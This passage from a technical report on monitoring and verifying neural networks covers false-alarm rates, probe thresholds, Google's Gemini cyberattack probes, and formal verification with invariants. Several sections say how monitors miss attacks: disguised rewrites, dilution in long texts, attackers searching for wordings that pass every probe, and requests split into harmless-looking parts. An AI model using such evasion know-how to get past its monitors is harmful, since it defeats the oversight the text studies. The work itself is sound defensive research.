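| Dangerous runs | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
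| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

Doubling the number of runs doubles the work but doesn't change the share in the last column. Soundness has little effect on that share either. A monitor that missed half the dangerous runs would raise 50 real alarms instead of 100, so the share would only halve.

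The false-alarm rate is easy to measure when nearly every run is harmless, because it is then close to the overall alarm rate. In the first row, the check raises an alarm on 1.001% of all runs, and an operator can measure this without labelling anything. The base rate is harder to measure. With a sound check, every dangerous run raises an alarm, so reviewers can estimate the base rate from a random sample of alarms, but a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three dangerous runs. With an unsound monitor, reviewers would also have to search the runs that raised no alarm.

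### Weighing an alarm against a miss

Suppose the operator could use a probe instead, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 20%. Compared with the sound check, the probe raises 90,000 fewer false alarms a day and misses 20 dangerous runs. The sound check is the better choice if one miss costs more than 4,500 false alarms. In general, if a miss costs c_M, a false alarm costs c_F and the probe's miss rate is m, the sound check is better when

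c_M / c_F > (1 − π)(β_sound − β_probe) / (πm).

The burden of an alarm depends on how the operator responds to it. If a person spends five minutes on each one, 100,000 alarms a day take about 8,300 hours, which is full-time work for more than 1,000 people. Avoiding one miss then takes 375 hours of review. That is far too much work to prevent a rude answer, but worth it to prevent help with a weapon that could kill thousands. If the alarm blocks the run, the operator wrongly refuses 100,000 requests a day. If it only starts a slower automatic check, each false alarm may cost a fraction of a cent.

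Reviewers also make mistakes, and someone who has dismissed 999 false alarms may well dismiss the real one. If the check flags every dangerous run but reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of real alarms, the system still misses 5% of dangerous runs.

### How Astrée got rid of its false alarms

Astrée is a sound analyser that looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) estimates that at a 5% rate, dismissing the false alarms by hand would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand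 lines.

The analyser's developers started with a control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They picked an alarm, traced it to the place where the analysis had lost precision, improved the analyser there and ran it again. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same cause appeared in many places. On their main program of 132,000 lines, the number of false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions.

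Many of the improvements were new abstract domains (families of over-approximations) chosen to suit this kind of program. Octagons bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Ellipsoids suit digital filters, and decision trees link numbers to yes-or-no variables. Relating all 10,000 variables to one another would have taken too much computation, so Astrée used 2,600 small octagons of about four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, and dropping the rest cut the running time from 100 minutes to 40.

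In November 2003, the static analyzer Astrée proved the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors without a single false alarm. In *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, Monniaux reports the same result for a more complex flight-control program of 380,000 lines, which Astrée analysed in ten and a half hours.

Airbus engineers later applied the tool themselves to a control program of about 200,000 lines. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how 467 alarms became none:

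- **467 to 327.** One frequently used piece of code made the computed ranges grow enormously. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added a new option.
- **327 to 11.** The engineers marked a section of an interpolation function for Astrée to analyse separately for each value of one variable.
- **11 to 0.** At least one of the remaining alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware readings were not too low and then divided by their sum, but the readings could change in between.

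The real error was among the 467 initial alarms. The engineers found it by investigating every alarm, which they could do because the list was finite and each fix was permanent.

These results depend on the kind of program. Software generated most of the code from engineering diagrams, and every program in the family repeats one loop that reads inputs, computes and writes outputs. The programs never request extra memory while running, and they use pointers only in a restricted way. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can bring back so many false alarms that the developers of the tool have to adapt the tool again. A successor, AstréeA, analyses programs whose parts run concurrently. ANR, the French research agency that funded it, reports that after four years AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, but it raised many alarms.

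### The rates developers tolerate

Most commercial bug finders are unsound, and their makers accept missed bugs to keep false alarms down. Around 2010, the company Coverity found that developers tended to ignore its tool when more than 30% of the alarms were false. The developers then began to label real errors as false too, which lowered their trust in the tool further. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20%.

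*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) sets stricter limits. A check that stops a program from compiling must have no false alarms, and a check that comments during code review may have up to 10%. Google counts an alarm as false if the developer takes no useful action, even if it is correct. For example, developers complained about once a week that one check had miscounted a function's arguments. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped when its authors reworded the message. If developers mark too many of an analyser's alarms "not useful", Google switches it off until its authors improve it.

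The timing of alarms can matter as much as their accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes an analyser that its developers believed had a false alarm rate below 20%. When they ran it overnight and assigned the alarms to programmers the next day, the programmers fixed almost none of the reported problems. When the same analyser commented on new code during review, programmers fixed over 70%. Facebook also accepts more false alarms for security and privacy problems, where a miss does more harm.

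These percentages are shares of alarms, but the 1% in the opening example is a share of harmless runs. By Coverity's measure, the check in that example has a false-alarm rate of 99.9%. To meet Google's 10% limit at the same base rate, it could raise only 11 false alarms a day, or about one in 900,000 harmless runs.

### Does a neural network meet Astrée's conditions?

A network is even more restricted than flight-control code. It has no pointers, performs a fixed number of operations for an input of a given length, and uses only a few kinds of operation. Abstract domains have also been built specifically for networks, such as those that keep attention weights summing to 1. Blanchet and colleagues, who developed Astrée, could not ask for any change to the code they analyzed, but a designer can train a network to have tighter bounds, as Casadio and colleagues did with their chatbot filter.

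Other conditions are harder to meet:

- **The specification.** The C language standard defines most run-time errors, so Astrée's users did not have to write a specification. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice.
- **A program known to be correct.** Blanchet and colleagues could treat every alarm as a fault in the analyser. A language model does sometimes produce dangerous output, so some alarms are real and someone has to find out which.
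- **Readable causes.** An Airbus engineer could trace an alarm to one piece of code and see why the ranges grew. In a trained network, the loss of precision may be spread over thousands of activations with no known meaning.
- **Stability.** Flight-control code changes slowly, but retraining can change every weight in a network.

Astrée also analyses all runs at once, before the program is used in flight. Its 11 alarms referred to places in the code, and once engineers had dealt with them, no more appeared until the code changed. A monitor judges each run separately, so it keeps raising false alarms for as long as people use the model. A proof about the whole network would avoid this, but only if the network is safe on every input in its domain.

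### High ranking scores, few detections

Developers mostly monitor activations with probes, which are not guaranteed to catch every dangerous case. They usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A check can have a high AUROC and still catch no dangerous cases. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every dangerous case and the other 92% score below every dangerous case. The AUROC is then 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, the threshold must be set above every dangerous case's score, so the check catches none of them.

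*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation, whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and whether a web agent will fail its task. For each monitor, Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

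| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Hidden instructions, average over the request | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Failed web tasks | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

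The first two monitors combine activations with text features, and the others use activations alone. The fourth AUROC was calculated on single attempts, and the others on whole cases.

At the 5% budget, the study's main monitor, which read only the last token, caught two of the 38 unsafe cases. A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none, although it ranked single attempts well. Gao decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, so he or she calls this evidence insufficient. With so few cases, the main monitor's true detection rate at this budget could be as high as about 18%.

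The thresholds for hidden instructions also exceeded their target false-alarm rates. The one set for 10% raised alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of a rate this high would have been 0.17%. The agent's tasks differed between the two sets, which may have shifted the scores.

Activations did help on the first two tasks. At the 5% budget, a monitor that used only the text caught 37.8% of high-stakes prompts, and adding activations raised this to 64.2%. Activations make the relevant information easier for a small classifier to find, although in principle the text already contains all of it, because the model computes the activations from the text.

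Training for a high AUROC can make a monitor worse at the threshold an operator uses. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. When Gao trained a version for a 5% limit, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

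### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

An agent may take many steps in one task, and a monitor can check each of them. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 22.6% with five checks, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Checks within one task are rarely independent, however. With ten checks, the chance is 5% if they always agree and 50% if their false alarms never coincide. The false-alarm rate per check therefore does not determine the rate per task, which is usually the one that matters to the operator.

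The upper limit, np, holds however the checks depend on one another, so a designer can use it to choose a false-alarm rate for each check. If a check runs at every token of a 1,000-token answer, a rate of 0.001% per check keeps false alarms to at most 1% of answers.

Gao's study of hidden instructions counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, to represent a system that retries. Any harmless attempt among the ten could cause a false alarm, so the threshold had to be high. At a 5% false-alarm budget, a text-based monitor caught only 5% of unsafe cases. When Gao counted one attempt per case, the monitor caught 36% at the same budget, though there were only 14 unsafe cases. A rate measured for one way of using an agent may therefore not apply to another.

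### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A designer can set a threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. As in the earlier calculation for misses, being 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α requires

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

This takes 59 cases for a rate of 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. It takes 29 cases for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Meeting Google's limit in the opening example would take about 2.7 million cases, less than a third of a day's traffic.

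The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. They also have to resemble the cases the monitor will face in use. For failed web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting "0% false alarms" would have been accurate but uninformative, because the monitor also caught no failures.

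Having enough harmless cases controls false alarms but doesn't help a monitor catch unsafe cases. For hidden instructions, Gao had 100 harmless cases, more than the minimum, but the main monitor caught only two of 38 unsafe cases when false alarms were limited to 5%.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added probes to versions of Gemini that the public uses. Detecting these requests is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax.

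The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. When attacks are rare, this weighting still counts a single miss as far worse than a single false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, each percentage point of misses covers far fewer requests than each percentage point of false alarms, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If attacks are ten times rarer, one miss counts as much as 100,000 false alarms.

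The table shows error rates on test sets, which may differ from the rates in actual use. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote to disguise them.

| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | Misses: short attacks | Misses: attacks in long texts | Misses: disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
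| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its score over all tokens. If an attack takes up a few lines in a text of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the average hardly changes. The attention probe weights some tokens more heavily, but the rest of the text still dilutes the attack. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short attack can raise the score however long the text is.

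Using the highest score also gives harmless text more chances to raise an alarm. One probe that took the highest score over single tokens caught every attack in long texts, but it also raised an alarm on 82% of harmless long texts, compared with 1.1% of short ordinary requests.

At the opening example's traffic, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 70,000 false alarms a day, so the selected probe is better suited to flagging requests for a second check than to blocking them. Kramár and colleagues also tried giving misses a fifth of their usual weight. The false-alarm rate on ordinary requests fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the probe missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of disguised ones.

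### Why zero misses on a test set does not make a check sound

A designer can always remove every miss from a test set by lowering the threshold until it is below the score of every dangerous example. But a sound check needs a threshold below the score of every dangerous input in X. Since the test examples are only some of those inputs,

lowest score over dangerous inputs in X ≤ lowest score over dangerous test examples.

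The lowest score among the dangerous cases in a test set equals the lowest score any dangerous case can get only if the test set includes a worst case. Suppose the lowest score in the test set is 0.40 and the designer sets the threshold at 0.39. An attack that scores 0.30 will get through, and an attacker who can try many wordings has a good chance of finding one.

A probe that catches every attack in one test set can still miss many in another. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes missed no attacks in long texts, but it missed 8% of short attacks and 23% of disguised ones.

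To turn a probe into a sound check, the designer needs a proved lower bound ℓ on its score:

for every x in X: if D(x) is true, then s(h(x)) ≥ ℓ.

Any threshold below ℓ then gives a sound check. A verifier can compute such a bound with the methods used earlier for danger scores if D has an exact definition and the network is small enough. The bound will usually be lower than the true minimum, and every harmless run that scores between the two raises a false alarm that a tighter bound would avoid. The designer can count these false alarms before deployment by running the check on a day of ordinary traffic without acting on its alarms.

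## Combining several checks

Suppose two sound checks cover the same danger and the same domain, and one raises false alarms on 8% of harmless runs and the other on 5%. An operator can combine them by treating a run as dangerous only when both raise an alarm. The combined check still misses no dangerous runs, because every dangerous run sets off both sound checks. It raises a false alarm only when a harmless run sets off both.

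### Requiring both alarms, or either

The combined false-alarm rate depends on how much the two sets of false alarms overlap. If they never coincide, the rate is 0%. If every harmless run that sets off the 5% check also sets off the other, it is 5%. If the false alarms are independent, it is 8% × 5% = 0.4%. In general,

max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) ≤ β_both ≤ min(β₁, β₂).

For 10 million runs a day, this means between 0 and 500,000 false alarms, or 40,000 if the checks' false alarms are independent. They are unlikely to be exactly independent, because harmless runs that resemble dangerous ones tend to set off any check. No combination of sound checks on the same activations can clear a harmless run whose activations match those of a dangerous one. Checks that lose precision in different places, such as one based on intervals and one based on zonotopes, should share fewer false alarms. The operator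 can measure how many they share on ordinary traffic.

Requiring both alarms can also save computation, because the operator can run the faster check first and the slower one only when the faster one raises an alarm. If the faster check takes 1 unit of time, the slower one takes 100, and the faster one flags 8% of runs, checking a run takes an average of 1 + 0.08 × 100 = 9 units instead of 101.

If the checks cover different dangers, the system has to act on either alarm. With one check for poison recipes and one for malware, requiring both alarms would let through any poison recipe that didn't also look like malware. If the two checks have false-alarm rates of 5% and 8% on runs that contain neither danger, together they flag between 8% and 13% of those runs, or 12.6% if the false alarms are independent. Fifty checks with a rate of 1% each may flag from 1% to 50% of harmless runs, depending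 on how much their false alarms overlap. To guarantee a total of at most 1% regardless of overlap, a designer has to hold each check to 0.02%. The same calculation applies to repeated alarms over a task.

Unsound checks, by contrast, can still miss dangerous cases when combined. If two probes each miss 10% of dangerous cases and the operator acts on either alarm, a dangerous case gets through only if both probes miss it. That happens in 0% to 10% of dangerous cases, and in 1% only if the misses are independent.

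| Checks | Alarm requires | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound checks, same danger | both | none | 0% to 5% (0.4% if independent) |
| Two sound checks, different dangers | either | none | 8% to 13% (12.6%) |
| Two probes that each miss 10% | either | 0% to 10% (1%) | 8% to 13% (12.6%) |
| Two probes that each miss 10% | both | 10% to 20% (19%) | 0% to 5% (0.4%) |

The 1% figure is usually too low, because some cases are hard for every probe. Suppose 10% of attacks are disguised, and each probe misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each probe then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%. An attacker who looks for wordings that pass both probes can raise the rate further. Google's selected probe for Gemini and the model that read the text could together miss between 0% and 21% of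 disguised attacks, judging only by their separate miss rates.

Adding a probe to a sound check doesn't improve the decision. If an alarm from both is required, the combination misses every dangerous case that the probe misses. If an alarm from either is enough, the probe adds only false alarms, because the sound check already catches every dangerous case. The probe can still help sort the sound check's alarms so that reviewers see the most suspicious runs first.

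### Why a chain of tight steps can be loose

Checks can also run in sequence, each covering one stage of a computation. If every step is sound, the whole chain is sound, as in the layer-by-layer bounds earlier. But the chain may not be tight even if every step is.

Let x lie between 0 and 1. One layer copies x into two activations, a and b, and the next computes a − b. The ranges for a and b are both exactly [0, 1]. From those ranges alone, the best bound on a − b is [−1, 1]. But a − b is always 0 because a and b are equal, and the separate ranges don't include that information.

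In a longer chain, such errors can multiply. Take a layer that turns a pair of numbers (u, v) into

((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2).

Applying this layer twice gives back the original pair. If u and v start between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic widens both ranges by a factor of √2 at every layer. The computed ranges are −2 to 2 after two layers and −1,024 to 1,024 after twenty, although the true values are back between −1 and 1 in both cases.

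Linear bounds and zonotopes reduce these errors by tracking relationships, but this takes so much memory that verifiers run out on large networks.

### Proving a network in pieces

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets a verifier work on one piece of a system at a time. Cut a network into N₁ and N₂, where N₂ takes the output of N₁ as its input. Let A be the condition on the inputs, G the condition the final output must meet, and I a condition on the activations at the cut. The verifier proves two statements:

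- if the input to N₁ satisfies A, its output satisfies I;
- if the input to N₂ satisfies I, its output satisfies G.

Together they imply that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying G. The proof that each piece is safe assumes that the previous piece meets its guarantee. The monitors that pair a region with a proof use the same rule but replace the proof about N₁ with a run-time test.

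*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) points out that choosing I is the hard part. It must be wide enough for the proof about N₁ to succeed and narrow enough for the proof about N₂ to succeed.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate this choice with a tool called CoVeNN. Their motivation was memory. On a graphics card with 24 GB, two leading verifiers could handle image classifiers with nine blocks of layers but ran out of memory at twelve. CoVeNN cuts the network into pieces and calls an existing verifier on each. In a small worked example with two activations at the cut, it proceeds as follows:

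1. The verifier computes sound ranges for the two activations, [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. These are too wide for the proof about N₂.
2. A search over sample inputs finds values only within [−2, 2] and [−4, 4].
3. CoVeNN guesses ranges in between, [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove these, but its computed bounds show that [−4, 4] and [−7, 7] do hold.
4. With these ranges, the proof about N₂ succeeds.

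A bad guess wastes time but can't make the result unsound, because CoVeNN passes on only ranges that the verifier has proved.

The researchers tested seven networks on 20 properties each. Four of the networks are ResNets that classify small photographs, and the other three are autoencoders, which compress a photograph and then reconstruct it. A property holds if, under small changes to one particular image, a ResNet's answer stays the same or an autoencoder's reconstruction stays close to the original. The last three columns show the number of properties proved.

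| Network | Layers | Neurons | Best existing verifier | Cutting only | Cutting and refining ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
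| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

Much of the gain comes from fitting the problem into memory. On the smallest ResNet, which existing verifiers could already handle, CoVeNN proved no additional properties. On the largest, splitting the network into three pieces was enough to prove 13 properties, while existing verifiers had proved none. CoVeNN describes the values at each cut with separate ranges, which loses the relationships between them, so it can fail to prove a true property. For 42 of the 140 properties, no verifier in the study found a proof or a counterexample. All of these results, including the million-neuron one, cover only images very close to the chosen ones.

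A check on a neural network can also be combined with a proof about the machine that contains it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from a safety property of the whole machine. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets the specification. People then use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the machine is safe with any network that meets the specification. The combined proof fails if the specification means different things in the two tools, for example if speeds are in metres per second in one and scaled to between −1 and 1 in the other. To prevent this, the paper proposes that engineers write the specification once, in a language called Vehicle, and have it translated automatically for both tools.

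### Loops

A controller's output affects its later inputs, and a language model's output becomes part of its next input, so a proof about one step doesn't cover what happens when the system repeats that step a thousand times.

A verifier can unroll the loop by computing a set that contains every possible state after one step, then using that set to compute the one for the next step, and so on. This covers a fixed number of steps, and the errors can grow at each one.

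The other approach is to find an invariant, a set J of states that the system never leaves. The proof has three parts:

- every starting state is in J;
- for every state s in J, the next state is also in J;
- every state in J is safe.

If the system starts in J and no step takes it out, it stays in J forever. So the verifier only has to analyse one step, however long the system runs. The earlier condition that a language model never leaves a region S of activations is an invariant of this kind.

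The ARCH competition shows how far unrolling gets. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools handled 12 benchmarks in which a neural network controls a simulated physical system. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, and the specifications covered between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Even so, several benchmarks were difficult:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 rounds. The tool CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of starting states to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.
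- **Flying a quadrotor.** CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes to cover five seconds of flight. CORA took 33 seconds.
- **Docking a spacecraft.** Simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. No tool solved the full problem, which the organisers attribute to its nonlinear safety rule.

Training can make unrolling easier. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

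The result also depends on how the model of the loop represents time. In a pendulum benchmark, the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved the system safe. The fourth, immrax, models the network as responding continuously and found a violation. A guarantee about how a controller interacts with a machine therefore has to include the timing.

### An invariant for a car

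A five-second guarantee is of little use for a car journey that may last hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method called VerSAILLE that gives guarantees with no time limit. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state, together with a proof that obeying the rule keeps the system safe forever. Control engineers have already published such proofs for some systems. The verifier then only has to show that

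for every s in J: the network chooses an action that the envelope allows in s.

This statement concerns a single use of the network and involves no simulation of the physical system.

One of their examples is a car following another that drives at constant speed. Let g be the gap between them, c the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. "The gap is above zero" is a safe condition but not an invariant, because a car can be too close and too fast to stop before it has hit anything. Stopping takes a distance of c²/(2B), so the invariant is

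g > 0 and c² ≤ 2Bg.

The researchers set B to 100 and let the network act every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25. The stopping distance is 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state is in J. If the network doesn't brake during the next 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 while the stopping distance stays at 3.125, and a crash becomes unavoidable. To stay in J, the network has to use at least about 22 of the 100 units of braking.

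In their tests, a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and a wrong decision close to this state led to a crash. The researchers retrained the network on the unsafe regions, which made it safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller could brake. The proof took 124 seconds and holds for a trip of any length. They also tried four tools that unroll the loop, on 0.009% of the same states. Only one produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered 0.1 seconds of travel.

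Teuber and colleagues also analysed networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The previous advice determines which network is used next. When the other aircraft was flying level, the networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and the other six were not. In one case, the networks advised the pilot to climb and then reversed that advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. These networks, with 270 ReLUs each, are the largest the researchers have verified.

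The third example shows why long tests are a poor substitute for verification. A network that steered an airship through random gusts completed 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the network's input space. The simulation did not reveal them because only rare sequences of gusts do.

### What would an invariant be for an agent that writes text?

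The car's invariant needs only two numbers. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) covers systems in which the network has no memory and the environment holds the whole state. A text-generating agent reads back everything it has written, so its state includes the full transcript. If it can use tools, the state also includes the files, accounts and people it has affected.

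For some dangers, an invariant is still easy to write. Suppose an agent may spend at most €100. "Spent ≤ 100" has the same flaw as "the gap is above zero". An agent that has spent €95 could take out a subscription costing €10 a month with a month's notice, and nobody could then prevent it from going over the limit. The invariant has to count these obligations:

spent + committed ≤ 100,

where "committed" is the total of all charges that nobody can cancel any more. This is the budget's stopping distance. An ordinary program can refuse any purchase that would break the rule, and the invariant then holds whatever the agent writes. Nobody has to analyse the network at all. Similar rules can restrict which files an agent changes or who receives its messages.

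Invariants about meaning are much harder to write. Someone could ask for dangerous instructions in ten harmless-looking parts. "No answer so far is harmful" would be true after nine answers, yet the tenth could complete the instructions. An adequate invariant would have to describe what the user can already piece together, including from other conversations, and a proof would have to show that no permitted answer supplies the rest. Nobody knows how to write such a condition. A crude substitute could allow each user at most two answers about any listed chemical, but this would block many chemistry students and fail against anyone with several accounts.

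### What happens after the alarm

An alarm protects nobody unless the response to it is safe. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex component and hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback when it raises an alarm. Shielding, which Corsi and colleagues used for their robots, is closely related. In both cases, a proof for the whole system needs two statements:

- for every s in J: if the monitor stays silent, the next state is in J;
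- for every s in J: if the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback keeps the system safe from s onwards.

The car's fallback is full braking, and J contains exactly the states from which full braking prevents a crash. A monitor that waited until the gap was nearly zero could detect every coming crash, but too late for the car to stop.

Stopping is not always safe. If an agent is moving a database and the monitor halts it after it has deleted the old copy but before it has written the new one, stopping causes the data to be lost. The designer can avoid this by requiring the agent to write and check the new copy before deleting the old one, so that it can stop safely at any point. If a person reviews the alarm, the system also has to remain safe while it waits. This is easy for a chatbot but harder for an aircraft, which has to keep flying during the review.

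False alarms trigger the fallback too. A car that brakes hard on an empty stretch of road may be hit from behind, and the two-car model above doesn't include a third car. In some tasks, the shielded robots also succeeded less often than the unshielded ones.

For a chatbot, the fallback is usually a refusal, which can also do harm, such as when someone needs urgent medical advice. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 10,000 does serious harm. With 10 million runs a day, the 5% check alone would cause about 50 such cases a day. Combining it with the 8% check would reduce that to about four if the two checks' false alarms were independent, but it would stay at 50 if they overlapped completely.

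## Applying the analysis to large models

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters (trained weights) in its smallest version, and the largest current models have more than a thousand times as many. Verifying a larger model takes more computation and memory for each bound, and the bounds are looser because errors have more layers to grow through.

### Why exact answers take too long

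An exact verifier decides whether any input in the domain is dangerous. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed dangerous input is an easy way to check it, but every known method for finding one can take exponential time. A method that was always fast would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that most researchers believe have no fast solution. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) traces the hardness result to a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, and gives it as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

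A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true is the best-known NP-complete problem. A network with one hidden layer can encode it. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its danger score is

s = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − t).

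The first sum is over the variables, and ReLUs can compute it because |x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). The second sum is over the clauses, where t adds x for each plain variable in a clause and 1 − x for each negated one. For "a or b or not c", the term is ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 0 for every other assignment of 0s and 1s.

The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause is true. So s can reach n/2 exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula, and a verifier that could always decide quickly whether it can would also solve the logic problem quickly. The hidden layer and the output make this a two-layer network, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) also describes verification as NP-hard for networks of this size.

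The theorem concerns the hardest network of each size. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. A verifier can still be fast and sound if it sometimes fails to find a proof, as interval arithmetic does. Trained networks also need not resemble encodings of hard formulas, and branch and bound often finishes on them.

### Attention is hard even with two tokens

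Attention also makes transformers difficult to analyze. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which does the attention calculation with its own weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that finding the worst case of a single head is NP-hard even if the text has only two tokens and the values are fixed.

The hard part is the score, which multiplies a query by a key. Suppose every entry of q and k can vary between −1 and 1, and the verifier wants the maximum of

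Σ Mᵢⱼ qᵢ kⱼ,

where M comes from the head's weights. For any particular q, the best k is easy to find, because each kⱼ should have the same sign as the number it multiplies. But q itself has 2ⁿ patterns of signs to choose from. Picking the best one is as hard as dividing the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is another NP-complete problem.

Softmax does not add to the difficulty. When each score has its own range, Rezazadeh and Davoodi find the softmax's worst case by sorting. The worst case of the whole head is also easy to compute exactly if the query is fixed and only the keys vary. In the first layer, a query depends only on its own token, so it stays fixed while other tokens change. In later layers, the query also depends on those other tokens, so this exact computation no longer works.

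The same paper proves that if the scores can move by a moderate amount, no fast method can always give even an approximate answer to within a certain constant fraction of the output's range. So a fast incomplete verifier can still be sound for every attention head, but its bounds will be loose on some heads.

### Texts of any length

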